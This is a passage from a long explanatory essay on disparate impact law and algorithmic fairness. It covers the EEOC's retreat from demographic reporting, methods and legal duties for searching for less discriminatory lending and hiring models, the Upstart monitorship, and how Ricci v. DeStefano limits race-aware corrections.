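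In its July proposal, the EEOC (2026) also raised a constitutional objection. Because the government was making employers classify workers by race, the agency thought the requirement probably had to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. It doubted that the requirement could pass, since it covered every large employer, including those no one had accused of wrongdoing. The agency added that the racial categories were arbitrary. People with origins in Southeast Asia, for example, belonged to none of the minority groups on the first form, counted as white on some of the agency's forms by 1973, and counted as Asian or Pacific Islander by 1978.

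The agency also objected to the cost. It had spent more than $18 million on contractors in five years to collect the data, according to Reed Smith's *What's new in U.S. employment reporting requirements*. Lucas put employers' costs at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, voted against the change both times. She said that "erasing data won't erase discrimination" but will make it harder to prove. Karla Gilbride, the agency's general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that investigators would lose a quick way to decide which employers to examine. A group of former Democratic commissioners and legal counsellors called the claim that companies routinely use the data for quotas "unsupported speculation". They argued that tracking the figures leads employers to look for unnecessary barriers in their own policies.

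The agency's worry about misuse has some basis. Its proposal cites a case in which a court found that a jury could conclude a hospital company had fired a white man because of his race or sex during a diversity drive. But a few such cases cannot show how often employers misuse the data, or that the federal form causes the misuse. An employer that wants to hire by race can count its own workers without the form. The objection to the categories is fair, but it applies to almost any racial comparison. An impact ratio for Asian applicants can hide a large difference between Korean and Indian applicants, and the usual remedy is to use finer categories.

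Lucas's best reply to her critics is that the EEOC can still demand demographic data when it investigates a particular employer, as it has in an investigation of Nike for alleged discrimination against white workers. A targeted request can also obtain more useful records than the form did, including data on applicants. But someone first has to suspect the employer, and the EEOC cannot obtain data on race that the employer never recorded. The EEOC's general personnel recordkeeping rules remain in force, but they mostly require employers to keep records they have already made.

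Many employers will probably continue to collect the data. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobbying group, told the EEOC that many companies plan to keep collecting it to help them comply with discrimination law. Jennifer Robins, an employment lawyer, told Savage and Olson that her firm generally advises clients to "stay the course", because private lawsuits will continue and the data can help an employer defend itself. Those employers will be able to audit their hiring software, but regulators and applicants will usually need an investigation or a lawsuit to see the results.

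## Finding a less discriminatory model

A defendant that has justified its practice can still lose if the plaintiff identifies a less discriminatory alternative. Caro and Nelson (2024) observe in *The Arity of Disparity* that plaintiffs often can't win without identifying one. In *Bomar v. Board of Education*, the employer won without a trial, and the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling. According to Constangy's *Disparate impact liability*, the court did so partly because the plaintiffs had not identified a practice that would have served the employer's purposes with less discriminatory effect.

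Alternatives to older practices are hard to devise and slow to test. The Boston police officers had to design a two-stage drug test and argue about how it would have worked. A software developer can create an alternative model by changing one setting and retraining, and can do this thousands of times. The search for a less discriminatory alternative, the last step in a disparate impact case, also matters more for models because a model built to predict default will often meet the business necessity requirement in the step before.

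### Equally accurate models can select different people

Suppose a lender has 500 white and 500 Black applicants, and 400 in each group would repay. Its model makes 100 mistakes, all of them rejections of people who would have repaid. If 90 of those people are Black, the lender approves 78% of white applicants and 62% of Black ones, an impact ratio of 0.79. Another model might also wrongly reject 100 people, but 50 from each group. It would be as accurate, and the lender would approve 70% of each group.

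Developers make many choices that have no single right answer, such as how to fill in missing data, and each choice leads to a slightly different model. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "model multiplicity" for the existence of many equally accurate models, meaning models whose performance differs by less than some small margin. It concludes that a model with a disparate impact almost always has an equally accurate but less discriminatory alternative. A developer who compares models only for accuracy has no particular reason to choose the one with the smallest disparity.

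Even if a less discriminatory alternative almost always exists, the improvement might be tiny. Black and colleagues acknowledge that a search may not find a large improvement. When a model makes few mistakes, there are few to redistribute, and nobody knows in advance which changes will help most.

### How developers search

To search for a less discriminatory model, a developer usually trains a set of candidate models, tests each one on records it was not trained on, discards those that predict too poorly, and picks the remaining model with the smallest disparity. The main search methods differ in how they produce the candidates.

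The simplest way to look for a less discriminatory model is to drop or replace features. The developer retrains the model without a feature, or with a better version of it, and checks how accuracy and disparity change. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, give the example of gross income, which can understate how much older applicants have available to spend because more of their income may be tax-free. A lender could adjust for that instead of ignoring income. Changing what the model predicts can also help. In research on tax audits, predicting how much money an audit would recover, instead of whether someone had underpaid, reduced disparities without any new data.

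A developer can also keep the features and vary the settings. A random forest, for example, combines the outputs of many decision trees, and the developer chooses how many questions each tree can contain. Even with the same settings, a different random starting point produces a different forest.

Reweighting changes how much each training record counts. One common formula gives a record from group $g$ with outcome $y$ the weight

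$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of white and Black borrowers, and 90% of the white borrowers and 70% of the Black borrowers repaid. Each Black borrower who repaid gets a weight of 0.40/0.35, or about 1.14, and each Black borrower who defaulted gets a weight of 0.10/0.15, or about 0.67. After the white borrowers' records are weighted by the same method, the repayment rate is 80% in both groups, so training is less likely to produce a model that uses other features as stand-ins for race. However, the weighted data no longer match what happened, which can make predictions worse.

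Another method is to add a disparity penalty. Ordinary training minimises prediction loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. With a penalty, the software instead minimises

$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda \times \text{disparity}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to reduce the disparity. When it is zero, the disparity has no effect on training. In a variant called adversarial debiasing, the developer trains a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model whenever the prediction is correct.

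| Method | When the developer uses the protected characteristic |
|---|---|
| Dropping or replacing features | When comparing finished models |
| Varying the settings | When comparing finished models |
| Reweighting | When preparing the training data, and again when comparing models |
| Disparity penalty | Throughout training, and again when comparing models |

None of these methods requires the lender to give the finished model an applicant's race. But they are all race-aware, and lawyers disagree about which of them the law allows. A lender that doesn't record race also has to estimate it before comparing the candidate models.

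### Choosing among three models

In this invented example, a lender has tested three models on the records of 10,000 people.

| Model | Error rate | White approval rate | Black approval rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0% | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| B | 10.2% | 58% | 49% | 0.84 |
| C | 12.0% | 57% | 54% | 0.95 |

A lender that accepts no increase in measured error will keep model A, one that accepts an increase of half a percentage point will choose B, and one that accepts two points will choose C. If the lender instead scores each model as its error rate plus $\lambda$ times the shortfall of its impact ratio from 1, A has the lowest score when $\lambda$ is below about 0.014, B when it is between about 0.014 and 0.16, and C when it is higher.

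Choosing B over A looks easy to defend. B made 20 more mistakes in 10,000 decisions, but the standard error of each model's error rate is about 0.3 percentage points, or 30 mistakes, so B might well make fewer mistakes than A on another sample. C made 200 more mistakes than A, which is too many to explain by chance. The lender would have to decide whether C's higher impact ratio justified the extra mistakes.

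### Evidence from public datasets

Gillis and colleagues developed a method that searches exhaustively through linear models, which score people by adding up weighted features. Their measure of disparity, $\Delta$, is the gap between groups in wrongful rejections, meaning the share of people who would repay but whom the lender turns down. Given an existing model $f_0$, the method looks for the model $f$ that solves

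$$\min_f \Delta(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(f) \le R(f_0) \ \text{ and } \ A(f) \le A(f_0)$$

Here $R$ is the overall rate of wrongful rejections, and $A$ is the rate of wrongful approvals, the share of people who would default but whom the lender approves. Unlike trial and error, an exhaustive search can prove that no linear model meets the conditions on a given set of records.

They ran 18 audits, using three public datasets, two types of original model and three sets of lending conditions. The audits compared men with women in two of the datasets. In the third, from the credit-scoring company FICO, they compared people with thin credit files to everyone else. None of the audits compared racial groups. The search found an alternative with a smaller gap every time. In one FICO audit, the gap in wrongful rejections fell from 13.9 percentage points to 3.3 on the records used for the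 search, and from 10.2 to 2.3 on fresh records.

On fresh records, the gap narrowed in 15 of the 18 audits, but the alternative model kept both published error rates at or below the original's in only two audits. Some of the increases in error were small enough to be chance, but others were not. In one audit of German loans, wrongful approvals rose from 34% to 62%, and no lender would regard that model as equally good. The search had 56 features but only about 200 records, so it could easily fit quirks of those particular borrowers.

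Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested a much simpler approach in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. They trained 10,000 versions of each model, changing only the random seed or the sample of training records. They then repeatedly drew up to 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates, and measured it on separate data. The table compares the chosen version with the average version. Utility is a score that rewards correct selections and penalises wrong ones.

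| Data and model | Change in the selection-rate gap | Change in utility | How often the chosen model was really the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US incomes, decision tree | −4.5 points | No clear change | 73% |
| US incomes, logistic regression | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| US incomes, random forest, new samples | −1.0 point | +0.012 | 37% |
| US incomes, random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |
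| German loans, all models | No clear change | No clear change | 0.4% to 1.8% |

The random forests improved on both measures, so reducing a disparity does not always lower accuracy. But the improvements were small, and there were none on the German data, where the search found the best of 100 candidates about 1% of the time, roughly as often as picking at random would. Laufer and colleagues attribute this to the small sample and to the small disparity in the original models. Both research teams used the same income and German loan data, which are decades old, so their findings are weak evidence of how much a present-day lender could gain.

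### The search at Upstart

A more realistic test took place at Upstart, whose software assesses consumer loan applications for partner banks. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that Upstart's use of education data could disadvantage borrowers of colour. The three organisations agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

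In Relman Colfax's *Third Report of the Independent Monitor* (2022), the monitor looked for a less discriminatory model only if a disparity was statistically significant and the impact ratio was below 0.90. Only the disparity in approval rates for Black applicants met both conditions. The monitor found no evidence that any individual input was a close proxy for race, so there was no obvious variable to remove, but it could not rule out that the model was combining inputs into a proxy.

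The monitor's team tried many combinations of the existing inputs and retuned the model's settings. They would not recommend an alternative that performed meaningfully worse, created a significant new disparity for another group, or predicted risk much less accurately for one group. Because a model's future performance is uncertain, they estimated a range in which Upstart's existing model was likely to perform and accepted alternatives likely to fall within it.

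The search found a model that the monitor thought would probably have been a viable alternative, but Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was complete. The monitor therefore recommended that the company apply the same method to its new models. Relman Colfax's *Fourth and Final Report of the Independent Monitor* (2024) says that Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations but rejected its standard for deciding when an alternative performs well enough, a disagreement the two sides never resolved. Upstart argued that the monitor's approach would reduce accuracy unacceptably and proposed a different approach, whose claimed benefits the monitor did not validate. The company has since promoted adversarial debiasing in *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*.

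The Upstart case is good evidence that a search can find a promising alternative to a commercial model, even by changing only the model's inputs and settings. It is weaker evidence that the alternative would have worked, because Upstart never used it to make loans. The data also covered only people who had taken out Upstart loans, so neither model could learn from good applicants whom earlier versions of Upstart's model had rejected.

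### What lenders do

Many lenders now search for less discriminatory models. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), by the nonprofit Upturn and several academics, examines their practices through interviews with 35 people who work in or around fair lending. Two of the academics, Emily Black and Solon Barocas, also helped write the proposal for a legal duty to search. Upturn reports that search methods vary widely. A few interviewees described training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest whose performance was within 1–2% of the best, while others did much less. Interviewees partly blamed the variation on regulators, who had never explained exactly how lenders should test for disparities.

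Interviews make it harder to argue that searching for a less discriminatory model is impractical, at least for a large lender, but they can't show how much these searches reduce disparities.

### Hindsight

A firm has to choose its model before it knows who will apply, but a plaintiff sues after the firm has records of who applied and whom the model rejected. Laufer and colleagues point out that someone with those records can almost always find a model that would have produced a smaller disparity, even if the firm could not have identified it in advance. Nearly every firm would be liable if finding such a model were enough to win.

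They argue that courts should judge a firm's search by what the firm could have known at the time. A firm that trains several versions of the same kind of model should choose the one that best balances usefulness and disparity on the data it has. A plaintiff could still object that the data were unsuitable, for instance because the firm trained its model on people in one country and used it in another. The standard seems fair because it excuses bad luck but not a failure to search.

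### When accuracy limits what a search can achieve

If groups have different repayment rates, a perfectly accurate model will approve them at different rates. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants in group A would repay, and 500 of 1,000 in group B. A perfect model would produce an impact ratio of 0.63. To equalise the approval rates, the lender would have to make 300 mistakes among the 2,000 applicants, an error rate of 15%, by rejecting people in A who would repay, approving people in B who would default, or both.

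A lender whose model has an error rate below 15% cannot eliminate the disparity without making more mistakes, but above 15%, an equally accurate set of decisions with no disparity exists in principle. Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this result and argue that the limit rarely matters in practice, because most real models are not accurate enough to reach it. A lender whose model is wrong 20% of the time therefore can't use the difference in repayment rates to show that the disparity is unavoidable.

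However, the calculation assumes that someone can know who will repay and reassign the mistakes one person at a time. A real model has to treat people with identical data identically, so it might be unable to approve one and reject another. The calculation can show that a less discriminatory alternative is mathematically possible, but it doesn't produce a model that achieves it.

### Searching every possibility

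Finding the least discriminatory model is also computationally hard. Suppose applicants fall into types, and approving each type widens or narrows the gap between groups by some amount. The firm wants a set of approvals whose effects on the gap nearly cancel out without making the model less useful. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding such a set is at least as hard as the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. No known method solves every large case of such problems quickly.

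This is a good defense for a firm accused of failing to find the best model, but not for one accused of failing to find a better model than the one it used. The same researchers describe an efficient way to get close to the best model, although it assumes full knowledge of the population. They think a firm that misses a good alternative is more likely to have lacked information than computing power.

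A firm also needs to know when to stop searching. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes that it keep training models as long as the expected reduction in disparity is worthwhile. If candidates differ only at random, the chance that the next one has a smaller disparity than all $n$ before it is $1/(n+1)$, or 1% after 99 candidates. Trying a different kind of model may be more productive at that point. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends searching across model types as well as within one, using mortgage lending as its example.

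*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether an alternative exists that is at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair. The test assumes there is none and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. With few records, the test often fails to detect an alternative that does exist, so a firm should not treat a failure to find one in a small sample as proof that there is none.

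### Alternatives that hurt the people they are meant to help

A smaller gap in approval rates does not necessarily make anyone better off. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $4,000 on each default. A new model approves 50 more applicants from the disadvantaged group, of whom 40 repay and 10 default. The lender gains $40,000 and loses $40,000, so the new model serves its needs equally well. But if each borrower who repays gains $1,000 from the loan and each who defaults loses $10,000 through fees and damaged credit, the 50 borrowers are $60,000 worse off in total.

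Laufer and colleagues prove that such cases can arise whenever firms and consumers weigh mistakes differently. They propose also requiring that an alternative leave consumers no worse off, which adds little computation. Nobody knows exactly how much a default costs each borrower, but checking the lowest and highest plausible costs is enough, because an alternative that passes at both will pass at every cost in between. The law does not clearly require this check. A firm could reasonably cite harm to borrowers as a reason to reject an alternative, but a court should want evidence, since a lender could otherwise justify almost any rejection as for the applicant's own good.

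### Who has to search?

The Fourth Circuit, which ruled against the *Bomar* plaintiffs, once put this burden on employers. Soon after *Griggs*, it held in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* that an employer had to show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose equally well with less racial impact. Other appeals courts followed. In 1975 the Supreme Court suggested in *Albemarle* that plaintiffs could point to an alternative after the employer had justified its practice, and in 1991 Congress wrote that sequence into Title VII.

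Black and colleagues want to move part of the burden of searching for alternatives back to the firm. Under their proposal, a firm could not justify a model with a disparate impact unless it had reasonably searched for less discriminatory alternatives before using the model. It would need a process for obtaining or estimating demographic data, measuring disparities, searching for alternatives, and deciding when to adopt one. It would also have to record why it stopped searching. How much a firm should spend on the search would depend on its resources, what its competitors do, and the size of the disparity. The plaintiff could still propose an alternative that the firm had missed.

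The practical case for having the firm do the search is strong, because it has the data, the software and the staff, and its developers already compare many candidate models for accuracy. Adding a measure of disparity to that comparison takes little extra work. The search is much harder for an outsider. The Upstart monitor had the company's cooperation and still needed most of two years, by which time the model had changed. In Derek Mobley's case against Workday, the plaintiffs have struggled even to get the data they need to measure a disparity.

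The legal case is less certain. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), the longer law review version of the same scholars' proposal, acknowledges that no court had yet addressed the question. It argues that a practice is hardly "necessary" if the firm could easily have found an equally effective one that did less harm, and it cites a 2006 appeals court decision that treated alternatives as part of the employer's burden. But Title VII says that the plaintiff must demonstrate the alternative, so a court could reasonably conclude that Congress had already made the search the plaintiff's responsibility.

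HUD's 2013 housing rule also makes the plaintiff prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The agency reasoned that neither side would then have to prove a negative. That is a good objection to making a firm prove that no alternative exists, but not to making it show that it looked for one. Federal regulators had moved towards expecting lenders to search for alternatives, according to Gillis and colleagues, but agencies have since largely abandoned disparate impact. For now, a duty to search is mainly a proposal, though a firm that has searched will be better prepared if somebody sues.

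### How much accuracy can a firm be made to give up?

Upstart and its monitor disagreed about how effective a less discriminatory alternative must be, which the courts have not settled. In 1988 Justice O'Connor wrote that an alternative should be equally effective, taking its cost into account, but she did not have a majority. *Wards Cove* adopted her view a year later, but Congress overrode that part of the decision in 1991. Some courts still use the phrase "equally effective". Others have read it to mean comparable rather than identical, and HUD declined to use it.

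Regulators have sometimes expected firms to give up revenue. When the CFPB accused the car lenders Honda and Toyota of letting dealers charge discriminatory markups, it identified three alternative policies for each company. Black and colleagues note that all of them would have reduced the lenders' interest income. Both cases ended in agreed orders, so they show what one regulator wanted but don't establish what a court would require.

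The monitor treated two models as equal if their ranges of likely performance overlapped. It warned that if an alternative has to match the original exactly on a chosen measure, lenders "may rarely if ever" adopt one. Some lenders already accept a larger loss of performance than the monitor asked them to. Relman Colfax describes firms that tolerate a 5% fall in a standard measure of how well a model separates good borrowers from bad ones, because they would not rebuild a model over a decline of that size. Such a firm would struggle to convince a court that the same decline was unacceptable in a model that reduced a racial disparity.

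Upstart's worry is still reasonable. A model that scores slightly lower is more likely than not to be slightly worse, even if the difference is within the margin of error. If a lender updates its model often and accepts a small loss each time, the losses could add up. The lender could prevent this by comparing every alternative with the most accurate model available instead of the one in use. A firm's ordinary tolerance for error seems a better guide than requiring exactly equal accuracy, which treats differences that nobody can reliably measure as business needs.

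### Can a model that nobody built count?

Black and colleagues report that courts reject speculative alternatives and require evidence that a proposed alternative would reduce the disparity. A plaintiff therefore cannot win just by citing model multiplicity and claiming that a less discriminatory model must exist. Multiplicity alone does not establish how much that model would reduce the disparity, or whether the reduction would hold for new applicants.

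An expert who trains an alternative model on the defendant's own data can offer much more concrete evidence, because both sides can run the model on records that neither used to build it and compare the results. Gillis and colleagues designed their method partly for this purpose, since it needs only data on the relevant population and the original model's overall error rates. They still think the firm should treat the result as a reason to rebuild its model, not as a finished replacement, and their results on fresh records support that caution.

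Under Title VII, the employer must also have refused to adopt the alternative. This is hard to show when an expert built the model for the lawsuit, because the employer had no earlier chance to adopt it. A plaintiff could offer the model to the employer and sue over any later use of the old one, but that would do little for people the employer had already rejected.

The clearest evidence of refusal would be a better model that the firm built but decided not to use. Black and colleagues would make the firm explain that decision. But a firm that trains 100 candidates has to reject 99, and in the tests on income data, one of the rejected random forests usually turned out to have a smaller disparity than the chosen model. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing firms merely because a rejected model later proves better. If courts did that, firms would be safest training as few candidates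 as possible. It would be fairer for a court to ask whether the rejected model already looked better, on both accuracy and disparity, when the firm turned it down.

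## When correcting a model becomes unequal treatment

An employer that replaces its hiring model with a less discriminatory one has looked at its applicants' race and, partly because of what it saw, changed who gets an interview. An applicant who would have done better under the old model may call that discrimination too. Written out as an argument, the conflict is:

1. The law penalises an employer whose practice causes an unjustified racial disparity.
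2. The employer can't find and reduce such a disparity without attending to race.
3. The law also forbids the employer to make decisions because of race.
4. An employer that obeys the first rule may therefore break the second.

The first premise is true but covers fewer cases than it seems to. If the model is job-related and no suitable alternative exists, the employer has no duty to change anything, so there is no conflict. In practice, the employer seldom knows in advance how a court would rule on either point.

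The second premise holds for finding a disparity but not always for reducing one. Obermeyer and his colleagues had the hospital software's model predict chronic illness instead of cost, using the same new target for every patient. According to Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the model predicted about as well as before and the racial gap shrank substantially.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Title VII forbids an employer to take adverse action against someone because of race, but it doesn't forbid the employer to know about race. Kim points out that organisations routinely collect demographic data, and that courts have let employers recruit more widely to attract more diverse applicants. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what the employer does with the information. In the leading case, a city used that information to throw out an exam.

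### The New Haven firefighters

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city rarely held these exams, and the results would govern promotions for two years. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, said he had spent more than $1,000 to buy study materials and pay a neighbour to read them onto tape, and had studied 8 to 13 hours a day.

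The city paid a consulting firm $100,000 to develop the exams. The firm interviewed serving officers and rode along with them, deliberately oversampled minority firefighters in its research, and put two minority assessors on every three-person oral panel. The city's contract with the firefighters' union required the written exam to count for 60% of the score and the oral exam for 40%.

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
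|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the lieutenant exam | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Passed the captain exam | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Eligible for the 8 lieutenant vacancies | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Eligible for the 7 captain vacancies | 7 | 0 | 2 |

The impact ratios ranged from 0.34 to 0.59, far below the four-fifths threshold. The samples were small, and by the usual formula the gap between white and Black lieutenant candidates is about 1.9 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. But nobody disputed that the results were enough to start a disparate impact claim.

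Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. After five public meetings, the board that had to certify the results split two to two, so the results did not take effect and nobody was promoted. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter, all of whom had passed, then sued. The trial court ruled for the city, reasoning that wanting to avoid a disparate impact is not discriminatory intent, and that the city had treated everyone alike by discarding everyone's results. The appeals court agreed.

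The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy wrote that whatever the city's aim, it had rejected the results because the higher scorers were white, and that this was disparate treatment unless the city had a lawful justification. He considered three possible rules:

- The firefighters argued that avoiding a disparate impact could never justify a race-based decision. Kennedy replied that Congress had prohibited both kinds of discrimination, and that courts should give effect to both prohibitions.
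- Their fallback was that the employer must actually be violating the disparate impact rule. Kennedy thought this would bring voluntary compliance almost to a standstill, because employers are rarely certain.
- The city argued that a good-faith belief should be enough. Kennedy feared that employers would then discard sound tests at the first sign of a disparity, which would amount to a quota system.

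He settled on a standard from constitutional cases about government programmes that remedy past discrimination. Before taking a race-based step to avoid disparate impact liability, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable.

A disparity alone does not meet that standard, because the employer might still win at the two later steps of a disparate impact case. New Haven had little evidence that it would lose at either. The consulting firm had tied the questions carefully to the job, and the city had never asked for the technical report it had contracted for. The city suggested three alternatives. Raising the oral exam's weight to 70% would have let it consider three Black candidates, but it had no evidence that this weighting would be equally valid. Rounding scores to create ties would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible,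 but Kennedy held that doing this after seeing the results, to raise minority scores, would itself be unlawful. The third, testing candidates in simulated emergencies, came from a competitor of the consulting firm who had not studied the exam in detail and advised the city to certify the results anyway.

*Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) quotes Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent, which argued that a reasonable effort to comply with the disparate impact rule is not discrimination. Justice Samuel Alito, who joined the majority, doubted that compliance was the city's real motive. He thought a jury could find that the mayor's staff wanted to please a politically important group of voters.

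Kennedy limited the ruling in a way that matters for software. He wrote that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The city's mistake was to discard the results after candidates had studied for a test on announced terms. Kennedy added that if New Haven had certified the results and then faced a disparate impact suit, it could have defended itself with strong evidence that discarding them would have been disparate treatment.

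Bent doubts that an employer could usually meet the strong-basis standard for correcting a model. A model built to predict good employees is probably job-related, and he assumes that any fairness constraint reduces accuracy somewhat, so the corrected model would not be equally valid. Later research on model multiplicity weakens that assumption. If a firm finds a less discriminatory model that is about as accurate, it has good evidence that it could be liable for refusing to switch. That argument doesn't help a firm whose fairer model makes clearly more mistakes.

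### The ban on adjusting scores

Title VII also has a narrower and stricter rule, added in 1991, that bars employers from adjusting the scores of "employment related tests", using different cutoffs, or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to race-norming, the practice of grading people of different races by different standards.

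Bent cites a Chicago case in which an appeals court said that adding ten points to every Black candidate's score, or altering scores to give each racial group the same average, would break this rule. In a Shreveport, Louisiana, case, another appeals court held that separating exam scores by race and sex amounted to using different cutoffs. Courts have been more lenient about fitness tests, and one upheld a requirement of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women.

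The ban applies even when different treatment would improve predictions. Bent imagines a city whose written exam predicts success well for white firefighters but not for others, while a field exercise does the reverse. Weighting the written exam at 75% for white candidates and 25% for everyone else would be illegal, even though it might identify better captains in both groups.

It is unclear whether the ban covers AI models. Kim suggests that a model that scores people on existing records, such as résumés, may not be a "test", since the applicant performs no task. By that reasoning, the pymetrics games are more clearly a test than a résumé screener is. An employer would be unwise to rely on this distinction, because the general ban on disparate treatment would probably still apply. Lenders have no equivalent rule about tests, but *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) concludes that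 race-specific credit cutoffs would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on race-based decisions.

### From measuring a gap to using separate cutoffs

The table ranks six steps an organisation might take, from least to most legal risk. The ranking is a judgment, since Kim found no case law directly on race-aware algorithms when she wrote.

| Step | Can changing only an applicant's race change the decision? | Legal risk |
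|---|---|---|
| Measuring outcomes by race | No | Low |
| Removing a feature | No | Low if the feature is unreliable or unfair, higher if the only aim is to fix the numbers |
| Choosing among finished models | No | Moderate, and higher once applicants have scores |
| Using race in training but not in prediction | No | Moderate, and higher if the aim is proportional results |
| Giving the model race as an input | Yes | High |
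| Setting a separate cutoff for each group | Yes | Very high |

Measuring outcomes harms no applicant, and *Ricci* requires an employer to have evidence before it acts. But an employer that finds a gap and leaves it alone has created evidence for a disparate impact suit, and one that acts on the gap may be sued by people the correction disadvantages. After the Justice Department attacked the disparate impact rule in an opinion, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (June 2026) reported that labour economists had seen fewer new clients for broad audits in recent years. Lawyers and economists still advised employers to keep testing in case of private or state lawsuits. At one consulting firm, more clients wanted detailed analyses by race, sex and age, including how their practices affect white men.

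Removing a feature is easiest to defend when the feature is flawed. Kim gives the example of supervisors who rate Black employees lower than equally productive white ones. If a developer removes those ratings from the training data, some white employees lose an advantage they had no right to. Even an employer indifferent to race would have reason to remove the ratings, since they are poor evidence of productivity. Kim is less certain about software that automatically deletes features correlated with race until the disparity is acceptably small. A designer who can't explain what was wrong with a deleted feature will find it hard to deny deleting it to reach a particular racial result.

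### Who loses when a firm switches models?

Choosing the fairer of two finished models applies the same rule to every applicant, but it changes who succeeds. Suppose a lender has 1,000 white applicants. Its first model would approve 600 of them. Its second would approve 580, rejecting 50 people whom the first would have approved and approving 30 whom the first would have rejected. The lender picks the second because it approves more Black applicants. This raises the question of whether the 50 lost their loans because of race.

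Bent thinks that plaintiffs who get access to a race-aware hiring algorithm could prove causation unusually easily. Unlike with a human recruiter, they could rerun the algorithm without the fairness constraint and see whether their own results change.

Kim replies that there is no correct model to use as the baseline, because so many are defensible. She cites research by Emily Black and Matt Fredrikson, who found that leaving one person out of the training data can change the prediction for someone else. The 50 rejected applicants were never entitled to have the first model used, and another 30 white applicants gained from the switch.

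Kim's argument is strongest when a developer compares many candidate models and counts disparity as one criterion from the start. It is weaker if a lender finished the first model, planned to use it, and replaced it only after seeing the results by race, because the first model is then a real baseline. Banks and colleagues warn that courts could apply *Ricci*'s reasoning to an employer that adopts a less accurate model to narrow a racial gap, or that retrains its model on reweighted data. Bent adds that rejecting models until one satisfies the four-fifths rule invites comparison with a quota.

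The timing of a correction therefore matters. *Ricci* protects people who prepared for a test on announced terms, and few applicants prepare for a résumé screener. But a company that scores 5,000 applicants, checks the racial breakdown and then rescores them with another model is much closer to New Haven's position. Unless the company has strong evidence that the old model is unlawful, it would be safer to finish evaluating the current applicants with that model and use the new one for the next vacancy.

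### Race inside the model

Some methods, such as disparity penalties, use race during training but not as an input to the finished model. Kim reports that several vendors of hiring software advertise this approach, and that Zach Harned and Hanna Wallach consider it "just right" because it reduces bias without using race to make decisions.

But the finished model may still use proxies. In the earlier example of town two, neighbourhood predicts repayment only because most of group A live in the north and most of group B in the south. Suppose a lender there has a fixed number of loans to make and its model uses only neighbourhood as an input. A disparity penalty can then narrow the gap only by moving approvals from north to south. That would help the members of A who live in the south and hurt the members of B who live in the north. The penalty would turn neighbourhood into a proxy for group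 B, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model doesn't take group membership into account.

Pope and Sydnor's method, which averages race out of the predictions, is easier to defend because it is meant to stop the model from using race indirectly, not to produce a particular share of approvals. Kim similarly argues that a model is more vulnerable to legal challenge the more it seems designed to produce proportional results for their own sake.

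Giving the finished model race as an input can make it more accurate for everyone. Ho and Xiang imagine a technology company that favours applicants who took many optional computer science courses. Minority students took fewer because they felt alienated, and the number of courses they took is a weak predictor of their ability. A model given each applicant's race could give the courses less weight for that group. In support of such uses, Kim cites Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Hellman argues that the law resists racial classification but does not forbid it in every case, and that it is an overstatement to say algorithms may never use race.

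The employment-gap example shows why a court might disagree. The blind model rejected everyone with a gap in their work history, while a model that knew applicants' sex would approve the women and still reject the men. If one of those men sued, a court could apply the test that Justice Neil Gorsuch described in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. A woman with the same record would get the loan, so the man's sex is a cause of his rejection. Kim thinks that for software, the court should instead ask whether the designer's decision to use sex made him worse off. It did not, because the blind model would have rejected him too.

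Her approach is attractive because no man loses anything by the change. But older cases favour the man. Ho and Xiang describe Supreme Court decisions that stopped employers from charging women more for pensions, or paying them smaller ones, even though women live longer on average. The Court reasoned that even a true generalisation about a group does not justify treating an individual differently. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Court struck down a higher minimum drinking age for men even though police had arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of young women.

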